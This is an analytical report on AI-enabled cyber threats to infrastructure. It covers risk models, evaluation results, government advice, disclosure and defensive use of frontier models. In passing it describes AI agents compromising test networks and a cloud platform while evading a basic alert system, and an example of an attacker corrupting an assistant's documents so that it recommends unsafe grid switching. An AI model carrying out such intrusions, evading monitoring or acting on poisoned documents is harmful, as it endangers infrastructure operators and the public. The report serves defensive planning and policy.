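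Suppose the imaginary water utility supplies 300,000 people, and a two-day interruption costs about £83 per person per day, or £50 million in total. An attack that locks the utility's files costs it £2 million. All these figures are invented.

| Attacker and result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals lock the files | 0.5 × 10% × £2m = £100,000 | 2 × 15% × £2m = £600,000 |
| The same criminals go on to interrupt the water | 0.5 × 0.1% × £50m = £25,000 | 2 × 0.5% × £50m = £500,000 |
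| A hostile state interrupts the water | 0.01 × 20% × £50m = £100,000 | 0.012 × 30% × £50m = £180,000 |
| Total per year | £225,000 | £1,280,000 |

AI adds about £1.06 million a year, and more than 90% of that comes from criminals. The figure in the second row grows 20-fold because AI makes attempts four times as common and each attempt five times as likely to interrupt the water supply.

Doubling any input in a row doubles that row's result, so the inputs the analyst knows least about matter most. The next table starts from the total with AI and changes one input at a time.

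| Input | Plausible range | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal attempts a year | 0.5 to 10 | £0.46m to £5.7m |
| Criminals' chance of interrupting the water | 0.05% to 2% | £0.83m to £2.8m |
| Cost of an interruption | £1m to £150m | £0.61m to £2.6m |
| Criminals' chance of locking the files | 5% to 30% | £0.88m to £1.9m |
| State attempts a year | 0.002 to 0.05 | £1.1m to £1.9m |

The estimate depends most on the number of criminal attempts, which no test of a model can measure. The cost is £1 million if staff restart the pumps by hand before the reservoirs empty. Restarting them in time would cut the total by more than half, even though it wouldn't prevent any attacks.

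If 300 utilities were in the same position, the expected harm would be £384 million a year. Averages can be added this way even when one flaw exposes many utilities at once, but the total doesn't show how much more likely a shared flaw makes a disastrous year.

### How a Bayesian network combines the evidence

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network for these figures, a diagram of uncertain quantities and how they affect one another. With a spreadsheet, an analyst would have to decide by hand how each new test or incident should change the figures.

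Each quantity is a node with a set of possible states and a probability for each. One node might be whether criminals have a capable agent, with the states "yes" and "no". Arrows show which nodes influence which, so an arrow would run from that node to the node for the number of attempts. A node with an arrow pointing to it has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of the influencing nodes' states. The final node could be the risk, with states from "low" to "intolerable".

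Experts supply the starting probabilities where data are scarce. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each judgement as if it came from a number of past observations, with a higher number when the expert is more confident. Test scores and incident reports then count as further observations. When one probability changes, the software recalculates every other probability that depends on it. Analysts can also assume that the risk has become intolerable and use the network to find the most likely causes.

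The paper uses phishing as its worked example and offers a method for setting thresholds without proposing a particular one. It compares Bayesian networks with three alternatives, and finds red-amber-green charts too coarse to show small changes in AI ability and fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes) too rigid to update easily. Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, usually needs more historical data. Analysts can combine the two methods by running simulations on a Bayesian network whose inputs come from experts.

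Jackson and colleagues would test a network by checking, among other things, whether its structure matches known attack sequences and whether it predicts later incidents. They also warn that somebody has to keep revising the structure as attackers' methods change. A network built before criminals could use agents might have no node for agents, and new data alone would not add one.

### A small update by hand

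Suppose the criminals' 15% chance of locking the utility's files is an expert judgement given the same weight as 20 observed attempts, with 3 successes and 17 failures. An agent then succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts on a similar simulated network. Simply adding the two sets of results gives 9 successes in 30 attempts, or 30%.

But the simulation had no defenders. If the experts think real defenders would stop half of these attacks, the six successes count as three, and the new estimate is 6 in 30, or 20%. The expected harm to the utility rises from £1.28 million to £1.48 million a year. If the original judgement had carried the weight of 100 attempts, the estimate would have risen only to 16%. The choice of weight and the allowance for defenders can therefore matter as much as the test results.

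Incident reports enter differently. Suppose analysts think there is a 40% chance that criminals who target utilities have a capable agent. A neighbouring utility then reports a burst of fast, noisy login attempts. The analysts judge that such a report would be 60% likely if the criminals had an agent and 15% likely if they didn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.15) = 0.24 / 0.33 ≈ 73%

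The change in the probability that the criminals have an agent then changes the expected number of attempts. If they make 2 attempts a year with an agent and 0.5 without one, the expected number rises from 1.1 to about 1.6. A full network would also revise the chance of success.

### How experts supply the missing numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to fill in such a network. It models nine kinds of attack, two of which involve crossing from an office network into an industrial control system to sabotage a small or a large facility. Each model calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. The paper uses scores on Cybench and a second set of hacking tasks, BountyBench, to estimate how much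 AI changes each number.

No data connect a benchmark score to a gang's success rate, so the researchers asked experts for estimates. They approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. For each input and each level of AI ability, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. One model alone required 50 such estimates from each expert.

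The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities, such as how many criminals would take up this kind of attack. Some mistakes also went uncorrected. For example, one expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

Because the process is so slow, human experts estimated AI's effects for only one risk model, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, including both infrastructure models, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security experts. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so the two groups' estimates of AI's effect on total harm differed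 more than tenfold in some cases.

AI with the abilities available in late 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine models. It lowered the estimate in the espionage model, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original figures had, which is a fault in the method and not a reason to expect less espionage. According to the simulated experts, AI also couldn't yet help much with the sophisticated exploits needed against large facilities, but GPT-6 Astra's results have since made that judgment out of date.

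### What the published models estimate

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the world's losses from cyber attacks. Almost three-quarters of that would come from common crimes such as phishing and fraudulent business emails. The paper describes its inputs as illustrative guesses.

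The 60% estimate of the chance that a real attack on a large company succeeds comes directly from Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones, a cyber range. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives only 8.4%. Part of the difference is that the agent on the range started inside the network. Leaving out the initial break-in raises the stage-by-stage estimate to about 14%, still less than a quarter of the range score.

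The range score has surprisingly little effect on the total. A model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion in this calculation. The way a developer releases the model matters far more:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the files published | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |

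Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting keeps out almost all unskilled criminals but fewer state hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. Nobody has measured how well vetting works, so the 400-fold difference between the top and bottom rows is also a guess, but a difference that large is a good reason to measure it. The top row also describes something that has already happened with a different model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose files are now public.

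The infrastructure part of the calculation is much less convincing. It starts from 60 attempts a year worldwide to disrupt critical infrastructure, of which 10% succeed, each causing $3 billion in harm. It then assumes that AI adds 2% more attempts, only 0.2% of which succeed because the newcomers are mostly unskilled. The added harm is 60 × 0.02 × 0.002 × $3 billion, or about $7 million a year.

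This estimate counts only the additional attempts. If AI also raised the existing attackers' success rate from 10% to 11%, the added harm would be $1.8 billion, or 250 times as much. Anterola and colleagues assumed that a model like Mythos Preview wouldn't materially help states with these operations. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which needs to be checked again for each stronger model.

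Both groups also estimated the harm from ransomware against smaller firms without AI, and their results are more than 500 times apart.

| | Murray and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2,000 (10 groups, 200 each) | 500,000 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 20% |
| Damage per success | $800,000 | $550,000 |
| Harm per year | About $102 million | $55 billion |

The totals shouldn't match exactly, because Murray and colleagues consider only skilled groups that break in through software exposed to the internet. But the two damage estimates are almost the same, and nearly all of the difference in the totals comes from the number of attempts, which was also the input that mattered most for the water utility.

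### Checking a model against real incidents

Calibrating a model means adjusting it until its predictions match what happens. An analyst could fit it to incidents up to 2024, use it to predict 2025, and compare the prediction with that year's insurance claims, ransom payments and surveys of victims. The analyst could also check individual inputs against the public record. For example, the infrastructure figures above imply six disruptions costing $3 billion each in an average year, far more than the record seems to contain.

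Estimates of total cybercrime losses are very uncertain, even before accounting for AI. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, puts annual worldwide losses at about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, while Cybercrime Magazine's *The Cascading Economic Ripple Effects Of Cybercrime* (2026) repeats a forecast of $10.5 trillion for 2025. Only some of these figures include indirect losses or spending on defence.

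GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* discusses whether a 10% increase in cybercrime should be enough to trigger protections. On a $500 billion baseline, that would be $50 billion a year, but the totals are too uncertain for anyone to detect such an increase reliably. An extra $1 billion would be an increase of 0.2%. Regulators who chose either figure as a threshold would have to rely on a model to estimate when AI had caused that much additional damage.

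It is also hard to know how much harm to attribute to AI. Attackers don't publish their methods, and someone running an open-weight model leaves no records with its developer. Even a confirmed case may not count as added harm. If criminals used AI in 100 successful attacks and would have succeeded in 80 of them anyway, AI added 20. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argued that attacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year. That could be true even if the losses AI caused were much smaller.

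Published counts of AI-enabled attacks don't solve this problem. OECD's *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, contains an AI-written summary of a security company's claim that such crime rose by 1,500%. An analyst shouldn't use that figure in a model without knowing what the company counted and how it identified the use of AI.

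A model's predictions can be adjusted for missed cases before they are compared with the record. Suppose a model predicts four AI-assisted attacks a year that interrupt a utility's service, and investigators find none in a year. If investigators would have recognised every case, the chance of finding none is about 2% (e⁻⁴), so the prediction is probably too high. If victims report only half the attacks, and investigators recognise AI in half of those, the expected number of known cases falls to one. The chance of finding none is then 37%, so their absence is only weak evidence against the model. For an attack expected once in 20 years, the chance of seeing none in five years is 78%, even with perfect reporting.

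Better reporting would therefore improve these models more than greater precision in test scores. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing threat and incident information second in importance among their priorities for AI security.

### The argument over putting numbers on risk

Many security specialists distrust these calculations, with good reason. Uncertainty in the baseline alone means the $67.9 billion figure could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

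Severe attacks on infrastructure are also too rare to provide a reliable average, and the past may be a poor guide to them. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) takes as a sign that such attacks now threaten whole economies. An average can hide these extremes. A 0.1% annual chance of losing £100 billion has the same expected cost as losing £100 million every year, but only the first could overwhelm a government. It would be better to report the chance of losses above a few fixed amounts as well as the average. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also notes that an assessment need not reduce a risk to a single value.

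Attackers also adapt. Murray and colleagues hope that risk assessment for AI will develop as it did for nuclear power, where engineers calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of parts. Strengthening one valve doesn't make the others more likely to fail, but if large utilities improve their security, criminals may turn to small ones. A formula with a fixed number of attempts for each target wouldn't account for that change. Defenders adapt too, so a utility that loses its files in an attack will probably be harder to attack a few months later.

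People who refuse to use numbers still rely on the same assumptions. An official who calls an attack on the water supply "unlikely" is assuming something about how many attackers will try and how often they will succeed, and nobody can check those assumptions unless the official writes them down. The 500-fold disagreement about ransomware was easy to trace to one input because both groups had published their inputs. Two officials who disagree about whether a risk is "moderate" or "high" might never find the reason.

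A rough estimate can also be good enough for a decision. Suppose that separating the water utility's pumps from its office network costs £100,000 a year and prevents two-thirds of the interruptions. In the example with AI, that saves about £453,000 a year, so the utility should pay for it unless the estimate of harm is more than four and a half times too high. The same estimate would be a poor basis for deciding whether a developer may release a model if a small change to one guess could reverse the decision. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

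### Why whole systems matter more than one model's score

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, argues that studying attacks or models one at a time misses much of the risk to infrastructure. It also considers how attackers get in through suppliers, how failures spread between systems, whether people keep control, and whether organisations can respond and recover. By contrast, a cyber range mostly tests the attacker's abilities.

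The review gives the example of an electricity company that uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts one of the documents the assistant relies on, and it recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts the advice, neighbouring parts of the grid come under strain, and other software reuses the wrong information. The attacker may never have broken into a controller. The review is qualitative and doesn't estimate how likely this is, but the example shows how an expected-harm calculation could leave out an entire route to an outage.

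The water utility's pump contractor shows how much the wider system can matter. If the contractor used one login for 40 utilities, a single stolen password could expose all of them. Doubling a model's success rate would double the expected harm, while the shared login could multiply the damage from one success by 40. The cost for each utility might also rise, because all 40 would be competing for the same engineers and mobile generators. Model tests still matter because a more capable agent is more likely to find and use the shared login.

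The same reasoning applies to the electricity grid on a much larger scale. Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report, summarised in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, found that a catastrophic attack on the American grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyber attack on a grid. If the 225,000 customers affected by the 2015 attack in Ukraine were without power for six hours, they lost 1.35 million customer-hours, compared with 16.8 billion person-hours in the American scenario. An AI agent that can take over one electricity company's network makes the first part of such an attack easier. To estimate the chance that the rest would succeed, analysts need to know how many companies share the same weaknesses, how failures would spread between regions, and how quickly engineers could restart the grid.

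## Reporting results and acting on them

A developer, a minister and a water utility can each act on a worrying test result, but they need different parts of it at different times. The developer needs the result before release, when it can still add safeguards. The utility needs to know which connection to close first and has no use for an agent's logs.

The deadlines below are suggestions and run from the moment evaluators have confirmed the result.

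| Reader | What they have to decide | What the report should contain | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to delay or restrict release | Full logs, test conditions, and any way the agent got round safeguards | One day, and always before release |
| Intelligence agencies | Whether to revise forecasts and what to look for | Success at each stage, cost per success, the harness, and the traces the agent left | One day |
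| Ministers | Whether to press for a delay, pay for defences or warn a sector | One page with the finding, confidence in it, the main gaps and the choices | Two days |
| Software makers | How to fix a real flaw | Enough detail to reproduce it | As soon as someone confirms the flaw |
| Infrastructure operators and regulators | What to fix first | The kinds of weakness used, the protections that failed, and dates for action | One week |
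| Public | Whether companies and government are responding adequately | Model, safeguards, number of attempts, result, cost and limits | At release, or within a month |

After the Zero Energy test, an adviser could tell ministers that a model already on sale had taken over a well-protected test network in all 12 attempts, though nobody was actively defending it. Operators would find it more useful to be warned that an intruder inside a similar office network might gain full control within a day.

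### What NCSC advised in December 2026

AISI finished four days of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, according to Constantin. AISI published the result and NCSC issued its advice on 1 December, 18 days after the tests ended. Operators learned on the same day what the model could do and how to respond, but customers had already been using it for about two weeks.

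KBY Technologies reports that NCSC considered any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. NCSC gave technical staff three priorities:

1. Remove internet access from every system that doesn't need it. Put many of the rest behind a corporate login system, monitor them continuously and install fixes "within hours (rather than days)".
2. Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that staff can't scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that an intruder may already be inside.
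3. Strengthen everything else, with passkeys (logins tied to a device, which a fake website can't steal), tested backups and rehearsals for an attack.

For each system that stays online, NCSC wants staff to know that it is exposed, maintain it quickly enough, detect suspicious activity on it, and be able to isolate and recover it.

NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those without recognised baseline protections. This estimate is hard to use or check because "possible" isn't on the government's probability yardstick and "a proportion" could mean 1% or 60%. NCSC was clearer about the limits of the result, saying it did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

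The order of the priorities suits the imaginary water utility. Suppose 30 of its systems are on the internet, each needs ten fixes a year, and each fix takes two hours to check and install. Patching would take 600 hours a year, about a third of one employee's working time, and many fixes would arrive at night or on weekends. Taking 20 systems offline would cut the urgent patching to 200 hours for its two IT staff. They still couldn't safely patch pump controllers within hours, because a faulty fix might stop the pumps. The utility would do better to disconnect the controllers from outside networks and update them during planned maintenance.

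The government had issued a similar warning in April, after AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a letter sent to companies across the economy. Computer Weekly reports that minister Liz Kendall asked boards to discuss cyber risks regularly instead of leaving them to IT teams, and pointed businesses to NCSC's Early Warning service. A letter like this can persuade a board to spend money, but engineers also need a list of tasks like the one NCSC gave in December.

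### How much warning open-weight models give

NCSC expects open-weight models to reach similar abilities during 2027, based on how far they lag behind closed models. AISI measures this lag by matching an open-weight model to an earlier closed model with similar scores and counting the months between their releases.

In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

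On 8 December, AISI said the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four months after Claude Mythos 5, the closed model it matched, and Moonshot published the new model's files a month later. Aspen Digital quotes a similar view from XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, that the earlier GLM-5.2 would have been "the next Mythos" if it had come out six months sooner.

A regulator could use the lag to set a deadline for operators:

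D = R + L − M

The deadline for operators is the release date of the first closed model with the ability, plus the shortest plausible lag before an open-weight model matches it, minus a margin for operators who finish late. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first model to solve Zero Energy. A lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight model that could do the same between 3 January and 3 April 2027. Subtracting a one-month margin from the earlier date would make the deadline 3 December 2026, two days after AISI published the result.

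The regulator would have needed the result much sooner to set a useful deadline. An operator who took "during 2027" to mean the end of the year could be almost nine months late even if the lag were seven months.

Starting from 1 December, a regulator might set these dates for water utilities:

| Action | Deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect systems that don't need the internet | Immediately | Criminals can already download a model that beats basic protections |
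| Install all outstanding fixes on internet-facing systems, then new critical ones within 48 hours | 3 January 2027 | Four months after GPT-6 Astra's release |
| Separate the pumps from the office network | 3 April 2027 | Seven months after its release |
| Replace unsafe controllers | A funded plan by 3 April, with the work to follow | Replacement takes years |

AISI published so late that the January date leaves no spare time. The 48-hour limit is longer than NCSC wants, but a small utility could probably meet it with help from its suppliers.

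### Where the lag could mislead

AISI based its July estimate on only two open-weight models. The seven-month figure comes from tests of whole attacks, which matter more to infrastructure, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also didn't tune its harness for the open models, so the true lag may be shorter. It warned that it couldn't use the estimate to predict whether open models would match the large improvements of spring 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since largely removed that doubt, but the Astra models have brought another large improvement.

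Some attackers don't have to wait because they buy access from the illegal resellers that Martin described. Someone could also steal a closed model before its release, which would make the lag irrelevant.

A model that matches earlier leaders may also be much cheaper to run. At July prices, a 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. For $10,000, a gang could make about 118 attempts with Opus or 8,400 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek didn't get as far as a Claude model released seven months earlier, but a gang looking for weak targets might still prefer it. The lag measures how long the best open model takes to catch up, and many badly protected utilities were in danger before it did.

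### What to publish and what to keep secret

Most infrastructure operators have no staff with security clearance, so classified warnings can't reach them directly. Published results can, and they also make it harder for boards to dismiss the danger and let outsiders find mistakes. AISI disclosed the conditions that made Zero Energy easier to attack, so Zorz could list them. Without those details, readers might have concluded that no company's defences were worth having.

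Publishing results can also help attackers choose a model. AISI, for example, disclosed that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the test tasks and reported how much each success cost. But criminals can learn the same things by downloading the model and testing it. Publication probably helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can't each run their own tests.

Evaluators should withhold working exploits and details of unfixed flaws, because these save an attacker weeks of work. They should also withhold any task based on secret intelligence. They can still publish the model's name, the kind of target, the number of attempts, the cost and the limits of the test.

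Developers may stop volunteering models for testing if they fear that an evaluator will reveal trade secrets or publish damaging findings without warning. An evaluator can give the developer a few days to correct factual errors and request the removal of technical secrets. But if the developer could also veto the conclusion, its customers would learn only about good results. The evaluator and developer should agree on these rules before testing, and the evaluator should set the publication date.

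### The NSA and the encryption findings

In December 2026, American officials had to decide how much to disclose about a threat to encryption that had no quick fix. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the problem had been building since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

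The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied, and that some officials feared China could steal the work. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

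In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and promised safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption, but they did not announce a pause.

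The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is newer encryption based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. They now expect to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

Keeping the methods secret was reasonable because operators can start replacing old encryption without knowing how someone might break it. The water utility, for example, can already ask its pump contractor when the remote login will support the new standards. But the companies didn't name the affected algorithms, so operators can't tell which systems to replace first. Officials could give suppliers a ranked list of systems to replace without explaining the mathematics.

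The official warnings were also confusing. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. A threat can be serious in the long run without being immediate, but the agencies should have explained that in one document.

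The reported pause is harder to justify than the secrecy. A short pause could give the companies time to protect dangerous findings from theft, but during a long one, foreign researchers could find the same weaknesses while American defenders learned nothing new. The companies made a similar argument, citing cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making such discoveries.

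### Delaying a release and fixing flaws

VandeHei reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. Governments mostly rely on persuading developers to delay releases, since few can legally block them.

Delaying a closed model's release by two months would give defenders two more months if open-weight developers were catching up by training on its outputs, but much less if those developers were making the same progress independently. The delay helps only if defenders use the time, so a developer could release the model first to software makers and infrastructure security teams, then to everyone else once those groups have had time to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

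When a test uncovers a real flaw, the evaluator should tell the software maker privately and agree on a date for disclosure. Security researchers often allow 90 days. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so operators need to be ready to install it quickly. Martin reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. An evaluator that sends hundreds of unchecked AI-generated reports to a project like that could delay important fixes.

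### Using the models for defence

Britain has used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Martin describes Project DROMOS, which was planned as a four-week pilot. The government extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long pilot, possibly part of the same work, in which nine government organisations used AI agents to scan their public code. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The true cost was higher, because staff had to check the findings and some of the weaknesses were already known and under control. The agents produced possible findings much faster than people could check them. The government fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the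 407.

The teams also found that many models close to the frontier performed similarly at scanning code when given a well-designed process. Defenders and attackers who can read the same public code therefore don't have to wait for access to the newest model.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test that AISI ran on a separate copy of its own cloud platform. AI agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model succeeded by combining five steps, using less than £150 in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000. AISI has fixed the weakness, which its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed.

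The exercise also tested AISI's defences. A basic commercial alert system detected none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of their more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use other credentials. Utilities shouldn't assume their alert systems would detect an AI intruder.

Asking a model to review the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time. It produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, many of which were less serious or impossible to exploit. Two people at a water utility could spend weeks checking such a list, so it would be more efficient for a national team to check the findings for many utilities at once. The NCSC's planned £70 million NERV Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure, could do this. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber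 Shield, a network of AI agents that detect and block attacks.

The NCSC believes defenders will keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems, though it says this is "not a given". Its view is more optimistic than Dave Chismon's September warning, reported by Martin, that AI favours attackers. Defenders probably have the greatest advantage when they let models search copies of their systems, where mistakes do little harm.

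### When to test again

AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 56% in three months and almost sixfold in a year, so a utility that relied on annual tests would be using badly outdated results for much of the year.

| What prompts the test | What to test | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new leading closed model | Hardest company network and a control-system range | Before release, then the released version within 30 days |
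| A new open-weight model | Networks like those of small operators | Before the developer publishes the files |
| A better public harness or a large price cut | The same networks, with the cheapest capable model | Within a month |
| None of these | Cheap models and free harnesses | Every three months |
| A utility closes a weakness | The attack that previously worked | As soon as the work is finished |

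Evaluators have had mixed success with the second row. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the model's files were due for release, but AISI published its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro after the model was available to download. Four days is enough time to warn operators, but far too little for them to do much in response.

Each report should also have an expiry date, after which nobody should use its score to approve a release or put off a repair. AISI expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy and plans to repeat its cloud exercise, but it hasn't announced dates for either.
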